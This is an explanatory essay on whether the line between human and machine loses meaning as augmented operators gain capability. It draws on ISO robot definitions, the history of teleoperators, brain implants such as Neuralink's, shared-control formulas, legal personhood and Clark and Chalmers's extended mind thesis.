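# Whether the Line Between Human and Machine Loses Its Meaning as Augmented Operators Become More Capable

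## What the question asks

Human augmentation is the use of devices to extend what a person can perceive, think or do. The devices range from remote arms and powered suits to brain implants and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf. An operator is the person who directs such a machine, whether from a distance, from inside it or through an implant. An augmented operator is an operator together with devices that raise her abilities above those of an unaided person. A human–machine system is an operator and a machine treated as one working unit, which doesn't imply that they are one agent.

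As augmented operators become more capable, some people doubt that the line between human and machine still means anything, and wonder whether "robot" would be a useful name for an operator with enough machinery around or inside her. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with a degree of autonomy. Where people draw the line may affect who is held responsible for harm that operator and machine do together, and whose interests count when someone designs, repairs or switches off the system.

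### One operator in five cases

A woman might work in a store for hazardous waste, moving drums from racks to trolleys. Her job can involve machinery in at least five ways.

1. She stands behind a thick window and moves a remote arm with a joystick. The arm follows her hand and stops when she stops. Engineers call this a teleoperator, a system through which a person senses and handles things at a distance under her own continuous control.
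2. She wears a powered suit and lifts the drums herself. The suit adds force, and it corrects her movement when the load swings or her back bends too far. This is shared control: person and machine both contribute to the same movement.
3. She has a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that turns recorded brain activity into commands for a machine. The implant picks up which drum she means to move. An AI program then works out the reach, the grip and the path, and completes the movement.
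4. She tells forty machines to empty the hall by Friday. They divide the work among themselves, plan their routes and find a way round a blocked aisle. She may never hear about the aisle.
5. Artificial parts have taken over some functions of her brain, including some of her memory for where things stand and some of the planning of her movements. She may work with any of the machines above, or with her bare hands.

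The cases are not ordered from human to machine. In case 4 nothing artificial touches her body, although the machines do far more without her than the suit does. The cases are not ordered from weak to strong either, since a crane driver with two levers lifts more than anyone in a powered suit.

In case 5, and on most readings in case 3, the operator is a cyborg, a living organism with artificial parts joined to it by feedback. Clynes and Kline (1960) introduced the word, a contraction of "cybernetic organism", in *Cyborgs and Space*. They argued that it would be more logical to alter a space traveller's body to suit space than to carry an earthly environment along. Their devices would extend the body's unconscious self-regulation, so the traveller would not have to attend to them or steer them, and would hardly be an operator. Vance, in *The Merge*, a magazine profile of the first person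 to receive an implant from the American company Neuralink, calls him "the closest thing we have to a cyborg". That description fits the popular image of a cyborg, but patients with pacemakers met the definition decades earlier.

Implants like the one in case 3 had only begun to leave the laboratory by late 2026. In March, China's regulator cleared for sale an implant that reads signals from above the brain's outer membrane and uses them to work a pneumatic glove, according to the Chinese state media report *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (ECNS, 2026). In November, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the late stage of testing that can support a request for approval. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) stresses, however, that the implant remains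 investigational. Both devices restore part of an ability that paralysed people lack and most others have, so their users are not yet augmented operators in the strict sense.

### Four lines between human and machine

When someone asks whether a thing is human or machine, the answer may turn on any of four distinctions.

The material line separates what grew from what was manufactured. The control line concerns who selects the action, not who supplies the force. A joystick operator, for example, selects every movement of a robotic arm much stronger than her own. Selection happens at several levels, because someone or something has to choose the goal, the plan, the path and when to begin. The experience line separates beings that can feel or be harmed from objects that can only be damaged.

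Finally, the law distinguishes between persons, who hold rights and duties, and things, which persons own. Legal persons need not be human. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) explains that legal personhood is a formal status that lawmakers can confer on any entity they are prepared to treat as a holder of rights or duties. Corporations, for example, are legal persons, and they own property, sign contracts and appear in court under their own names.

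For most of history, nobody had to say which of these distinctions they meant. A warehouse worker grew rather than being built, chooses what to lift, can suffer and has rights, and none of this is true of a forklift truck. An augmented operator can count as human by some of these distinctions and as machine by others, and case 3 shows how far this can go.

On the material line, the woman with the implant is almost entirely biological, with a small manufactured object in her skull, while the arm and the program are entirely manufactured. On the experience line there is no mixture, since she can feel pain and fear and there is no reason to think that the arm can. A court would regard her as a person and the arm as equipment. Control is harder to classify, because she selects the drum and the program selects nearly everything after that. Someone who counts selections will call the movement mostly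 the machine's, but someone who ranks them by importance may still call it hers, since without her choice of drum there would be no movement. If the drum falls, an inspector who wants to know whether a human being or a machine dropped it has to say first what the answer is for, because more data from the control system will not produce a one-word answer.

Something close to case 3 has already happened, with words instead of drums. Bradford Smith cannot speak because he has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control voluntary movement. He types through a Neuralink implant. When people on the social network X remarked on how polished his replies were, he confirmed that Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, had helped to write them. "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft," he told *MIT Technology Review*, in a message that CAFE quotes. Grok wrote many of the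 sentences from the gist that Smith supplied. His statement establishes that he accepts responsibility for them, but not whether he chose each phrase the way someone chooses words while speaking.

In October 2026 Neuralink's engineers had the software do more of the selecting. They spent 72 hours at the home of another participant who had lost his speech, and built an agent that he starts by thinking "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. Grok then carries out the task on his computer by itself, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*, an enthusiast site's account of Neuralink's blog post. If the task is large enough, the arrangement starts to resemble case 4.

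The same visit produced a smaller change that matters just as much to the control line. Someone previously had to press a button to start and stop decoding speech, but software now infers from the participant's brain activity when he is trying to speak. Because a person no longer marks where a message begins, an error in the inference could make the system voice something he had not meant to send. Nobody outside the company can tell how often that might happen. CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that these are prototypes, that one participant has tried them, and that Neuralink has published no detailed figures on speed, accuracy or reliability.

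### Responsibility and moral status

Most arguments about augmented operators stem from two practical concerns, which philosophers call moral agency and moral status. A moral agent is a being that others can rightly hold responsible for what it does. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. Hurting a child wrongs the child, even if no parent or neighbour ever finds out, whereas smashing a vase may wrong its owner but not the vase.

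Moral agency has to do with acting for reasons. Fourie traces the modern discussion to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that a person answers by giving her reasons. A supervisor can ask a worker why she tipped a drum over and judge her reply. The question doesn't apply in this sense to a baby who tips a cup over, because the baby's movement has a cause but the baby has no reason for it.

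A being can have moral status without being a moral agent, as a baby does. A baby cannot be held responsible for anything, but nobody thinks that this makes its pain matter less. The law makes a similar distinction. A newborn can own a house but cannot sell it because, as Fourie points out, newborns have legal personhood but lack much of an adult's capacity to change rights and duties through their own acts.

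It is harder to say whether the reverse, agency without status, can occur. The most likely candidate is the corporation. The philosopher Peter French argued that a company's organisation chart and decision rules turn the acts of individual people into a decision of the company, which makes the company an agent. Manuel Velasquez replied that every action of a company originates in its members, and that we speak of a company's intentions only "as if" it had them. If French is right, people can blame an agent that nothing can hurt, whereas if Velasquez is right, the blame belongs to the company's members. Either way, showing that something is an agent that can be blamed does not establish that it deserves protection, or vice versa.

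The two concerns therefore involve different lines, since responsibility depends largely on control and the capacity to act for reasons, while moral status depends, on most accounts, on experience. In case 4 the woman's moral status is not in doubt, but she selected almost none of the forty machines' movements, and Fourie considers it unlikely that any AI technology meets the demanding threshold for moral agency. If a machine crushes a colleague in the blocked aisle, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one seems to have had enough control or knowledge to deserve the blame. In case 5 she may choose every movement and be responsible for it, but still wonder how much of her brain a surgeon could replace before the interests at stake were no longer hers.

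### Vague boundaries and meaningless ones

People who say the line between human and machine has lost its meaning often mean that they can no longer tell where it is. That is a complaint about vagueness, which is common and mostly harmless.

The standard illustration is an ancient Greek puzzle about a heap of sand. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and taking away one grain never turns a heap into something that is not a heap. By that rule, the single grain left after 9,999 removals is still a heap, which is absurd, although no step looked wrong. An argument of the same form applies to the operator. An unaided woman is human, and one more small artificial part never turns a human being into a machine, so she remains human however many parts surgeons replace. But the argument works equally well in reverse. The wholly artificial being at the far end of the series is a machine, and exchanging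 one small part for living tissue never turns a machine into a human being, so the unaided woman at the near end is also a machine.

The two conclusions cannot both be true, so the rule about small steps that they share must be wrong. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it. Some hold that a heap stops being one at a precise number of grains, which nobody can know. Others hold that statements about the middle of the series are neither true nor false, or that they are true to a degree. Hardly anyone concludes that heaps do not exist. Dusk is an everyday example, since noon differs from midnight even though there is no minute at which day turns into night.

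When a decision depends on a vague boundary, people stipulate a sharp one. For example, ECNS reports that under the Chinese approval, patients receiving the implant must, among other conditions, be between 18 and 60, have been diagnosed more than a year ago and have been stable for at least six months after treatment. The spinal cord does not change abruptly one year after diagnosis, but surgeons need to know on whom they may operate, so the regulator had to put the limit somewhere.

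A boundary is meaningless in a more serious way when nothing that anyone needs to explain or decide depends on it, which has little to do with whether its edges are blurred. People can be sharply divided by whether their surname has an odd or even number of letters, but nobody needs that division to explain or decide anything. Much of law and family life depends on the division between children and adults, even though it is blurred.

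This gives a way to test each of the four lines. We can compare two systems that fall on different sides of a line but are otherwise as alike as possible, and ask whether the difference should change anything else, such as how an engineer explains a failure, who pays for the damage, or whether the owner may switch the system off. If a line never makes such a difference, it can be dropped. The result may also vary with the purpose. A radiologist preparing a brain scan needs to know whether the patient has metal in their head, even if a judge in the same patient's lawsuit does not.

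The test also exposes an ambiguity in the idea that the boundary fades as operators become more capable. Greater capability alone does not move anyone across any of the lines. If the woman with the joystick had an arm ten times as strong, she would be as biological as before, select as much, feel as much and have the same rights. The effect depends on where the extra capability comes from. Handing over the selection of actions, as in cases 3 and 4, shifts her place on the control line. Replacing parts of her, as in case 5, shifts her place on the material line, and whether it also shifts her place on the experience line is one of the hardest disputes in the subject.

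### Four views and four disputes

There are four competing views of these cases. The first is that robots are defined by what they do without an operator, so a person who keeps control is not a robot, however strong her equipment, while the forty machines in case 4 may well be robots. The second is that there was never a firm boundary to lose, because people have always done part of their thinking and acting with tools. Its best-known form is the extended mind thesis, which holds that some objects outside the body are literally parts of a person's mind. The third is that an augmented operator remains a human being using a machine, in case 3 as much as in case 1. The fourth sets the boundary aside and holds that what matters morally is whether a being can feel or act for reasons, which calling it "human" or "machine" does not establish.

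They disagree on four questions. The first is whether operator and machine ever act as a single agent, or only as a person working closely with her equipment. The second follows from the first and is about who is responsible for what operator and machine do, which is most pressing when the program makes more of the choices than the person does. The third is whether an attached machine is part of the person, so that breaking it is assault and not just property damage. The fourth, raised by case 5, is whether a person survives the gradual replacement of her brain.

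## Robots defined by what they do without an operator

Many engineers judge a definition of "robot" by how well it serves a particular purpose, and they expect different purposes to need different definitions. In the waste store, for example, a safety engineer has to know which machines could start moving while someone is standing next to them, because those machines need fences, sensors or speed limits. An arm that moves only when the operator pushes a joystick is a different kind of hazard. For this purpose, what the machines can do when nobody is directing them matters more than their material, their strength or whether they look like people, so the engineer draws the boundary at the control line.

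### The ISO definitions

ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), which supplies the terms for ISO's other documents on robots, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy to perform locomotion, manipulation or positioning". It defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". A note adds that, for a particular application, one can evaluate the degree of autonomy by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people.

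A robotic device is a mechanism that uses the same technology as a robot but lacks at least one of a robot's characteristics. ISO's examples include a teleoperated remote manipulator, which lacks autonomy, and an unpowered exoskeleton, which lacks a motor. The operator is a "person designated to start, monitor and stop the intended operation".

The 2021 edition also added an entry for wearable robots. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision dated December 2025, defines a wearable robot as one that is "attached to and carried by the human during use" and provides a force that supplements or augments the person's abilities. By this definition, the robot augments the person but does not include them.

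Purpose also affects how robots are divided into types. The draft allows people to classify robots by either mechanical structure or intended use, so if two arms are identical, one could be an industrial robot in a car factory and the other a medical robot in an operating theatre.

The 2025 draft of the vocabulary keeps the remote manipulator on its list of things that are not robots, yet it describes teleoperation as the real-time control of a robot's motion by a human at a remote site. These entries are compatible if "robot" refers to what a machine can do, regardless of what it is doing at the moment. On this reading, a manipulator that can do nothing without its operator is not a robot, but a vehicle that can find its own way remains one while someone steers it by radio. ISO notes that mobile robots can have means of remote control in addition to autonomous operation.

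### How teleoperators and robots came apart

The word "robot" had a different meaning in its source, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where robots are artificial workers made from a synthetic living substance. The machines that engineers later called teleoperators have a separate origin in the nuclear industry.

In 1948 Ray Goertz and his colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory built a manipulator for radioactive material. The operator looked through a shielded window and moved a control arm, and steel tapes made a second arm on the far side copy the movement. The tapes also carried forces back to the operator's hand. In 1954 Goertz built an electric version that kept this force feedback. In a 1972 magazine article, *Spacemen Get Long Reach with Remote-Control Aids*, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recalled trying a pair of cable-operated arms at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.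 Within about ten minutes he had learned to open a matchbox behind thick glass, take out a single match, close the box and strike the match.

In *Telesensors, Teleoperators, and Telecontrols for Remote Operations*, Johnsen (1966) used "teleoperators" for electromechanical machines that a person operates from a distance. He was an official in the joint nuclear propulsion office of the US Atomic Energy Commission and NASA. The two agencies published *Teleoperators and human augmentation* (1967), a technology survey he wrote with William Corliss. As the title suggests, these engineers regarded remote manipulators as a way of extending people.

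Later definitions made the same connection. *Joining Teleoperation with Robotics for Advanced Manipulation in Hostile Environments* (Martin and Hamel, 1984) drew on a second survey, *Teleoperator control* (Corliss and Johnsen, 1968). It described a teleoperator system as a general-purpose, dexterous "man-machine system" that augments a person by projecting his ability to handle things into hostile environments. Other definitions included the word "cybernetic". Von Braun explained that this word separated teleoperators from preprogrammed machines such as record changers, and established that a human was always in the control loop. *Tele-operators* (McCloy and Harris, 1986) used it to exclude the industrial robots of the time as well. These writers thus distinguished teleoperators from robots, as ISO's vocabulary does by excluding remote manipulators from the class of robots.

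Usage of "robot" was never uniform. The US National Bureau of Standards counted "remote control manipulators" among its robot systems, but Martin and Hamel, who worked at Oak Ridge, wrote, "A teleoperator system is not a robot." Their definition of the system includes the person, so the statement applies to the augmented operator as a whole.

They acknowledged that both kinds of machine used similar motors, position sensors, amplifiers and even digital controls, so they did not base the distinction on hardware. Their diagram of a teleoperator shows the operator's control arm at the top and the working arm at the bottom, with position and force signals passing between them. They wrote that a typical robot resembles the bottom half, with a computer replacing the operator's movements by playing back commands that someone taught it earlier.

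That difference affected nearly every later design choice. An operator has to feel what the remote hand touches, so teleoperator designers kept friction and inertia low and used gears that forces could drive backwards. Industrial robots had no operator who needed to feel anything. Their designers wanted cheap, precise machines for orderly surroundings, so they chose stiff joints with high-ratio gears that forces could not drive backwards. The control line therefore passes the test for a meaningful boundary, since it explains why engineers built two otherwise similar arms differently.

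Performance had little to do with how robots were defined. Martin and Hamel compared how long tasks took by remote control and by hand. Remote work took about 8 times as long with two force-reflecting arms, 16 times as long with one, and 60 to 80 times as long with a joystick that had no force feedback. A repair that took ten minutes by hand would therefore take 80 minutes with two force-reflecting arms and at least ten hours with the joystick. Their table does not name the tasks, so the ratios are best treated as rough. Even so, remote operators were far slower than people working by hand, although they could work where no unprotected person could survive.

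Delay was one reason for giving the remote machine some autonomy. A radio signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the moon and back, so an operator on Earth sees an out-of-date picture of the arm. Sheridan, in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, reports that continuous force feedback makes control harder, because the delayed force pushes on the operator's steering hand and makes the system unstable. Operators could make a small movement and wait for the picture before moving again. They could also send a goal and let a computer at the far end correct the movement using its own sensors, without waiting for signals from Earth.

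Sheridan called this telerobotics, a form of teleoperation in which a human supervisor communicates goals, constraints, plans and orders, and the machine reports its progress and difficulties. Martin and Hamel similarly aimed for a "telerobot" that could work either by itself or under a person's real-time control. They expected teleoperators to become more automatic and robots more adaptable, which would reduce the apparent distinction between them. Sheridan called it simplistic and self-defeating to frame the problem as humans versus robots, because the useful question was how the two could cooperate.

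### Applying the definitions to the operator

ISO lists manipulators like the remote arm in case 1 as robotic devices, so neither the woman nor the arm is a robot.

The powered suit in case 2 is a wearable robot because it senses that a load is swinging and corrects the movement without her input. If it only multiplied the force of her movements, it would probably count only as a robotic device, but she would be the human wearing it in either case.

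In case 3 the arm and the AI program together make a robot, because the program works out the reach and the grip from its sensor data. The implant is a user interface, a means of exchanging information and actions between human and robot. The 2025 draft gives joysticks and microphones as other examples. By these definitions the surgeon is still an operator, even though the interface is now inside her skull.

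The forty machines in case 4 are robots too, and their division of the work is what ISO calls robot cooperation. The woman's part is easier to describe with a list from John Draper, in *Human factors in telemanipulation*, another paper from Oak Ridge. Draper distinguishes five things that a person may do when supervising a remote manipulator:

- programming it with symbols, including words
- teaching it by stepping through examples
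- controlling it by hand, continuously
- commanding it, which triggers something it already knows how to do
- monitoring it and deciding when to switch to one of the other tasks.

The joystick operator spends her day controlling, while the woman in case 4 commands and monitors. Draper also observes that ordinary telemanipulation is unusual because the machine mimics the user's actions, whereas other machines act on the user's decisions. As machines take over more of the work, an operator's job becomes less like moving an arm and more like managing staff, but she remains the operator.

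Superhuman performance is not part of any of these definitions, and a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck is still a robot. Greater capability alone therefore cannot turn an operator into a robot.

However, control is not all that keeps her out of the class. Suppose that she faints and the suit walks her to the exit. For that minute the program selects everything, so a definition based on control alone might have to count the woman and the suit together as a robot. ISO's definition avoids this result because only a mechanism can be a robot. It uses control to separate robots from other machines, but it relies on a prior distinction, closer to the material line, to determine what counts as a machine. Engineers can safely take that distinction for granted because they can normally tell a person from a machine. This is less safe in case 5, where surgeons have replaced parts of a person's body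 with equipment.

### When person and program steer together

In the cases so far, the robot and the operator have done separate parts of the work, but in shared control those parts mix. The 2025 draft calls one version semi-autonomous mode, in which a program and a person's manual input determine the motion at the same time. ISO notes that either can override the other, as when a person overrides the program to steer or the program overrides the person to avoid a collision.

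A simple way to combine them without a complete override is to take a weighted average of the two commands:

u = (1 − a)h + am

Here h is the human's command, m is the machine's command and u is the command sent to the motors. The machine's share, a, runs from 0, where the machine's command has no effect, to 1, where the human's command has none. An override sets a to 0 or 1.

Suppose that the woman in the powered suit is walking towards a pillar. She steers left at 10 centimetres per second and the program steers right at the same speed. If left is negative and right is positive, then h = −10 and m = +10. With equal shares, a = 0.5 and

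u = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0.

The suit goes straight on. Both parties had a sensible way round the pillar, and the average of the two leads into it. If the machine's share rises to 0.8,

u = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = −2 + 8 = +6.

Now the suit moves right, as the program commanded, but at little more than half the commanded speed, which may or may not be enough to miss the pillar. In both examples, the movement differs from what the woman selected and from what the program selected, so there is no straightforward answer to who chose it.

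Her contribution also can't be told from the program's when the two agree. If both steer right at 10 centimetres per second, then u = +10 whatever the value of a. A recording of the suit's path would look the same whether she did all the steering or none of it. This often matters with AI-assisted implants, because a good program aims at the same target as the patient.

If she had changed her command by one unit, the movement would have changed by 1 − a units, so with a = 0.8 she had a fifth of the influence she would have had alone. This is useful, but it omits the influence of whoever set a, probably a designer who was not in the building. The rule also covers only one level of selection, the direction of a step, and she may have had full control over which drum to fetch.

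This makes it hard to say how much autonomy a robot needs. ISO requires "a degree" and gives no minimum, so read literally, a suit with a = 0.01 might qualify. Even Goertz's electric manipulator of 1954 had motors that responded to differences in position without anyone attending to each correction. One could exclude the manipulator because keeping two arms aligned was not its intended task, but what counts as the task depends on how someone describes it. The suit can keep the load steady by itself, for example, but it needs her to get a drum onto a trolley.

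The two measures in ISO's note can also rank systems differently. The program in case 3 may make excellent decisions about grip and path but depend on the woman for every new drum. A simple patrol robot may run all night without anyone, yet make no decision more complex than turning round when it meets a wall. It is not obvious which has more autonomy.

The phrase "a degree of autonomy" therefore cannot define a sharp class by itself. This vagueness is mostly harmless in engineering, because standards writers can set limits where they need them. For example, ISO requires an industrial robot to be programmable in three or more axes, and the draft sets the "reduced speed" for manipulators at 250 millimetres per second. Legislators who attached liability to the word "robot" would have to set their own threshold.

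### Humanoids with a person behind them

The reverse difficulty arises when a machine looks like a robot but a person supplies much of what it does. Humanoids have often needed this help. *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* (Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova, 2013) reviewed ways for people to operate them remotely. At the time, software recognised objects, understood language and responded to social cues too poorly for humanoids to work alone in many settings. Very few humanoids were fully teleoperated either, partly because one person has trouble controlling so many joints.

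In a Wizard of Oz study, someone, usually the experimenter or a confederate, remotely controls a robot's movements, gestures and speech while a participant interacts with it. Researchers have often concealed the operator, so the participant may think the robot is speaking on its own.

ISO defines a humanoid robot as a robot with a body, head and limbs that looks and moves like a human. A human-shaped machine must therefore also meet the general definition of a robot. A machine that an operator controls entirely would fail for the same reason as the remote arm in case 1. One that keeps its own balance while a person chooses its gestures probably passes.

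Suppose a company sells a household humanoid that walks by itself but leaves difficult jobs, such as loading the dishwasher, to staff who drive it from an office. Since it can do some things alone, it still counts as a robot while they drive it. That classification may suit an engineer working out how the machine could fall on someone. The buyer probably cares more about whether a stranger is looking at her kitchen through its cameras, or who just answered her child, which she can't learn from the word "robot". An indicator light that comes on whenever a person takes over would be more useful to her than the correct classification. People who classify by purpose can easily accept this, but they then have to give up the idea that one boundary between operator and robot will serve everyone.

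Timing further complicates the example. Goodrich and colleagues describe "offline teleoperation", in which a therapist or another non-specialist programs the robot's behaviour between sessions. The robot can then make a gesture during a session with nobody at the controls, although a person chose that gesture beforehand. Whether the gesture happened "without human intervention" depends on whether the earlier programming counts as intervention.

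Engineers now expect more of an autonomous robot than they did in 1984. Martin and Hamel considered the industrial robot of that year quite autonomous because, once programmed, it needed no further intervention, even though it adapted poorly to changes around it. ISO's present definition also requires a robot to act on its current state and on what it senses. A humanoid that recites a script to a child, whatever the child does, would count as autonomous by the 1984 standard but hardly by ISO's.

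People may want a robot to remain a teleoperator even when better software would let it do the job alone. In autism therapy, the aim is for the child to relate to other people, and a therapist who operates the robot can use it to encourage this. Goodrich and colleagues also suggest that a human operator brings moral accountability in elder care and military use.

### Whose purposes count

Law offers the clearest precedent for classifying by purpose. The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926) that "person" in law means what the law makes it mean. Jurists had long disputed whether a corporation was a real being or a convenient fiction. Dewey pointed out that people had used each theory to support opposite political aims. He thought it more useful to ask what follows from giving something legal rights and duties. By this reasoning,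 a legislature could make the forty machines in case 4 a legal person, perhaps so that they could hold insurance, without discovering anything about their nature. It could also require a licence for anyone who wears a powered suit, and choose any legal term for the wearer.

Choosing a classification to suit a purpose works well for insurance and licences, but it is much less convincing when the classification determines who deserves protection, because the purpose is always someone's. Laws that classed enslaved people as property served slaveholders, who could buy, sell and inherit them with clear title. The classification achieved its purpose, but it was wrong because the people it classed as property had interests that already counted, whether or not it was useful for the law to recognise them.

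A defender of classification by purpose can reply that a good classification should, among other things, protect beings who can suffer. Slavery laws fail by that standard, so they don't count against the approach. But to apply the standard, she has to know which beings can suffer, and she can't learn that from how useful they are to anyone else. A hospital might find its records easier to keep if it listed the woman in case 5 as equipment because so much of her brain came from a supplier, but it would still be wronging her if she could feel what its technicians did.

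## The view that there was never a firm boundary

Some philosophers think it has always been harder than it looks to tell where the operator stops and the equipment begins, though ISO's vocabulary depends on engineers being able to do so. Most adults use a pen to multiply 347 by 86, because they would lose track of the digits without one. The calculation depends on both the person and the pen, so it is not obvious why only the person's part should count as thinking. If the pen's part counts too, the woman in the waste store was partly made up of her tools long before she had a joystick, and implants and AI programs only make this harder to overlook.

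### From Tetris to Otto's notebook

The argument that made this view famous starts with Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) takes its figures from a study of the game by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Using the rotation button takes about 300, including 200 to select the button. Players often press it before they know where the shape should go, because seeing the shape turn helps them find out whether it fits. Kirsh and Maglio called this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make thinking easier. People take a pragmatic action, such as filling a hole with cement, because they want the physical change itself.

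Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. It seems natural to count the implant's work as part of her thinking, since it does the job of mental rotation inside her head. But the button starts the same computation outside her head. Anyone who counts only the implant's work as thinking needs a reason other than location, because the dispute is about whether thinking has to happen in the head. Clark and Chalmers's general rule, known as the parity principle, is that if part of the world does something we would readily call cognitive had it happened in the head, then that part of the world is part of the cognitive process.

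In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the mind*, Chalmers credits the idea to Clark, who gave him a short article in March 1995 that already contained the Tetris comparison and the parity principle. A footnote in the 1998 paper lists the two authors "in order of degree of belief in the central thesis", with Clark first.

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, like cognitive processing, can extend beyond the brain. They compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga thinks for a moment, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street" and goes there too.

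We explain Inga's walk to the museum by her wish to see the exhibition and her belief about the address, which she held even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers explain Otto's walk in the same way, with his notebook in place of her memory. A critic could say that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. The critic would then have to mention the notebook when explaining nearly everything Otto does, which Clark and Chalmers consider as pointless as explaining Inga's actions by her beliefs about her own memory.

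They also imagine a twin whose brain is exactly like Otto's but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. The twin walks to a different street than Otto does, and only the difference between their notebooks explains why.

Clark and Chalmers think that the remaining differences between Otto and Inga are shallow. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, and she forgets things when she drinks. Otto has to read his information, but the robot in the *Terminator* films also sees its memories displayed in its field of vision, and they still count as memories. Clark and Chalmers recommend a wider use of "belief" because it explains more, much as engineers choose a definition of "robot" for its usefulness. They do not claim that Otto's case fits the ordinary use of the word.

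"The Extended Mind" also makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. It argues that memory, belief and reasoning can extend beyond the brain, but allows that experiences may depend on the brain alone. Otto's notebook can therefore be part of his memory without feeling anything, and the argument does not move the boundary of experience.

### Which devices pass

Clark and Chalmers give four features of Otto's notebook that make it a clear case:

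- he rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it
- the information is directly available, without difficulty
- he automatically endorses what he finds there
- he consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers call the last condition, that the person endorsed the information in the past, arguable, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception without ever endorsing them. As a device loses these features, the word "belief" fits it less well, and in intermediate cases there may be no fact about whether it fits. A guidebook that Otto opens once does not qualify as part of his beliefs. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably not qualify either for most users.

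The conditions apply more easily to stored information than to moving machinery. To apply them in the waste store, we have to ask what information each device stores or computes for the woman.

| Device | Constantly available | Easy to access | Automatically trusted | Endorsed in the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote arm (case 1) | Only at the window | Yes, by sight and touch | Yes, with practice | Nothing stored to endorse |
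| Powered suit (case 2) | Only while she wears it | No, its measurements never reach her | Yes, it acts before she can check | No |
| Implant and AI program (case 3) | Whenever the link works | Partly, she gets the movement but not the plan | Usually | The choice of drum, but not the path |
| Forty machines (case 4) | Yes | Only if she asks | By default | Only the goal |

None of them passes all four tests, so none plays the role for her that the notebook plays for Otto. The parity principle is broader because it covers processes as well as beliefs.

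Suppose the woman with the joystick nudges a drum to feel from its resistance whether it is full. The nudge is an epistemic action, like pressing the Tetris button, so by the parity principle the arm is briefly part of how she thinks about the drum. When she lifts the drum onto a trolley, she only wants to move it, and the arm is just a strong tool. The powered suit works somewhat like the cerebellum, a part of the brain that adjusts balance without anyone noticing. The suit is part of her cognition if the cerebellum's adjustments are, which is debatable because they are close to reflexes.

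Case 3 fits the parity principle best. A healthy person's brain works out the path of her reaching hand without her being aware of it, and we say that she planned the movement. If the AI program does the same work when the implant's user picks out a drum, its planning counts as hers under the principle. The implant's position in her skull doesn't strengthen the argument, because the principle rules out using a device's location to include or exclude it.

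Suppose the program also keeps a record of where every drum stands, and she acts on it without looking. The record is much like Otto's notebook, except that cameras made the entries and she never endorsed them. A defender can count the record among her beliefs by dropping the fourth condition, but then a technician who edits it overnight changes what she believes about the hall while she sleeps. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open.

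Unlike Otto, this operator may have lost no abilities. She could plan the reach and remember the drums herself, so the program might seem optional. *ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) addresses a similar worry. Some people can multiply 777 by 999 in their heads but prefer paper, and being able to do it mentally does not change what they are doing when they use paper. If that is right, we have as much reason to count a device as part of someone when it augments an ability as when it restores one.

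The forty machines in case 4 are the poorest candidates for being part of the woman. Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's memory can serve as part of another's mind, as when a waiter remembers a regular customer's favourite dishes, but the customer has to draw on what the waiter knows. The machines act on their information without her, so the blocked aisle changes their routes but never affects her thoughts. This independence is also largely why they are the most capable devices in the store.

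### Natural-born cyborgs and generative AI

In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), Clark turned the thesis into an account of human nature. He argued that he was a cyborg even though his body contained no chips or implants. Unlike Clynes and Kline, he cared less about what is joined to the body than about how closely a tool and a brain work together. Someone wearing a watch, for example, will answer "yes" when a stranger asks if she knows the time, and only then look at her wrist. With practice such tools become transparent, meaning that people attend to the task and no longer notice the tool. Clark held that human brains are unusually good at working this closely with tools, and that this does much to explain why human thought differs so much from that of other animals.

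Clark's standard does not help anyone who wants to classify operators. By that standard, the woman is a cyborg in all five cases, and so is the colleague who keeps the stock list on a clipboard. A safety inspector or a surgeon therefore learns nothing about a particular operator from the word "cyborg". Clark can reply that he was describing a species and had no need to sort its members.

Generative AI, which produces text or other content on request, is a harder test than a watch. Clark applied the extended mind to it in 2025, and Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* quotes him from that year: "The brain is unconcerned about where and how things get done." But Otto wrote his own notebook, whereas a chatbot produces sentences that its user has never seen or endorsed, some of them false. The fourth condition therefore fails at the start, and the automatic trust that made the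 notebook part of Otto becomes a risk.

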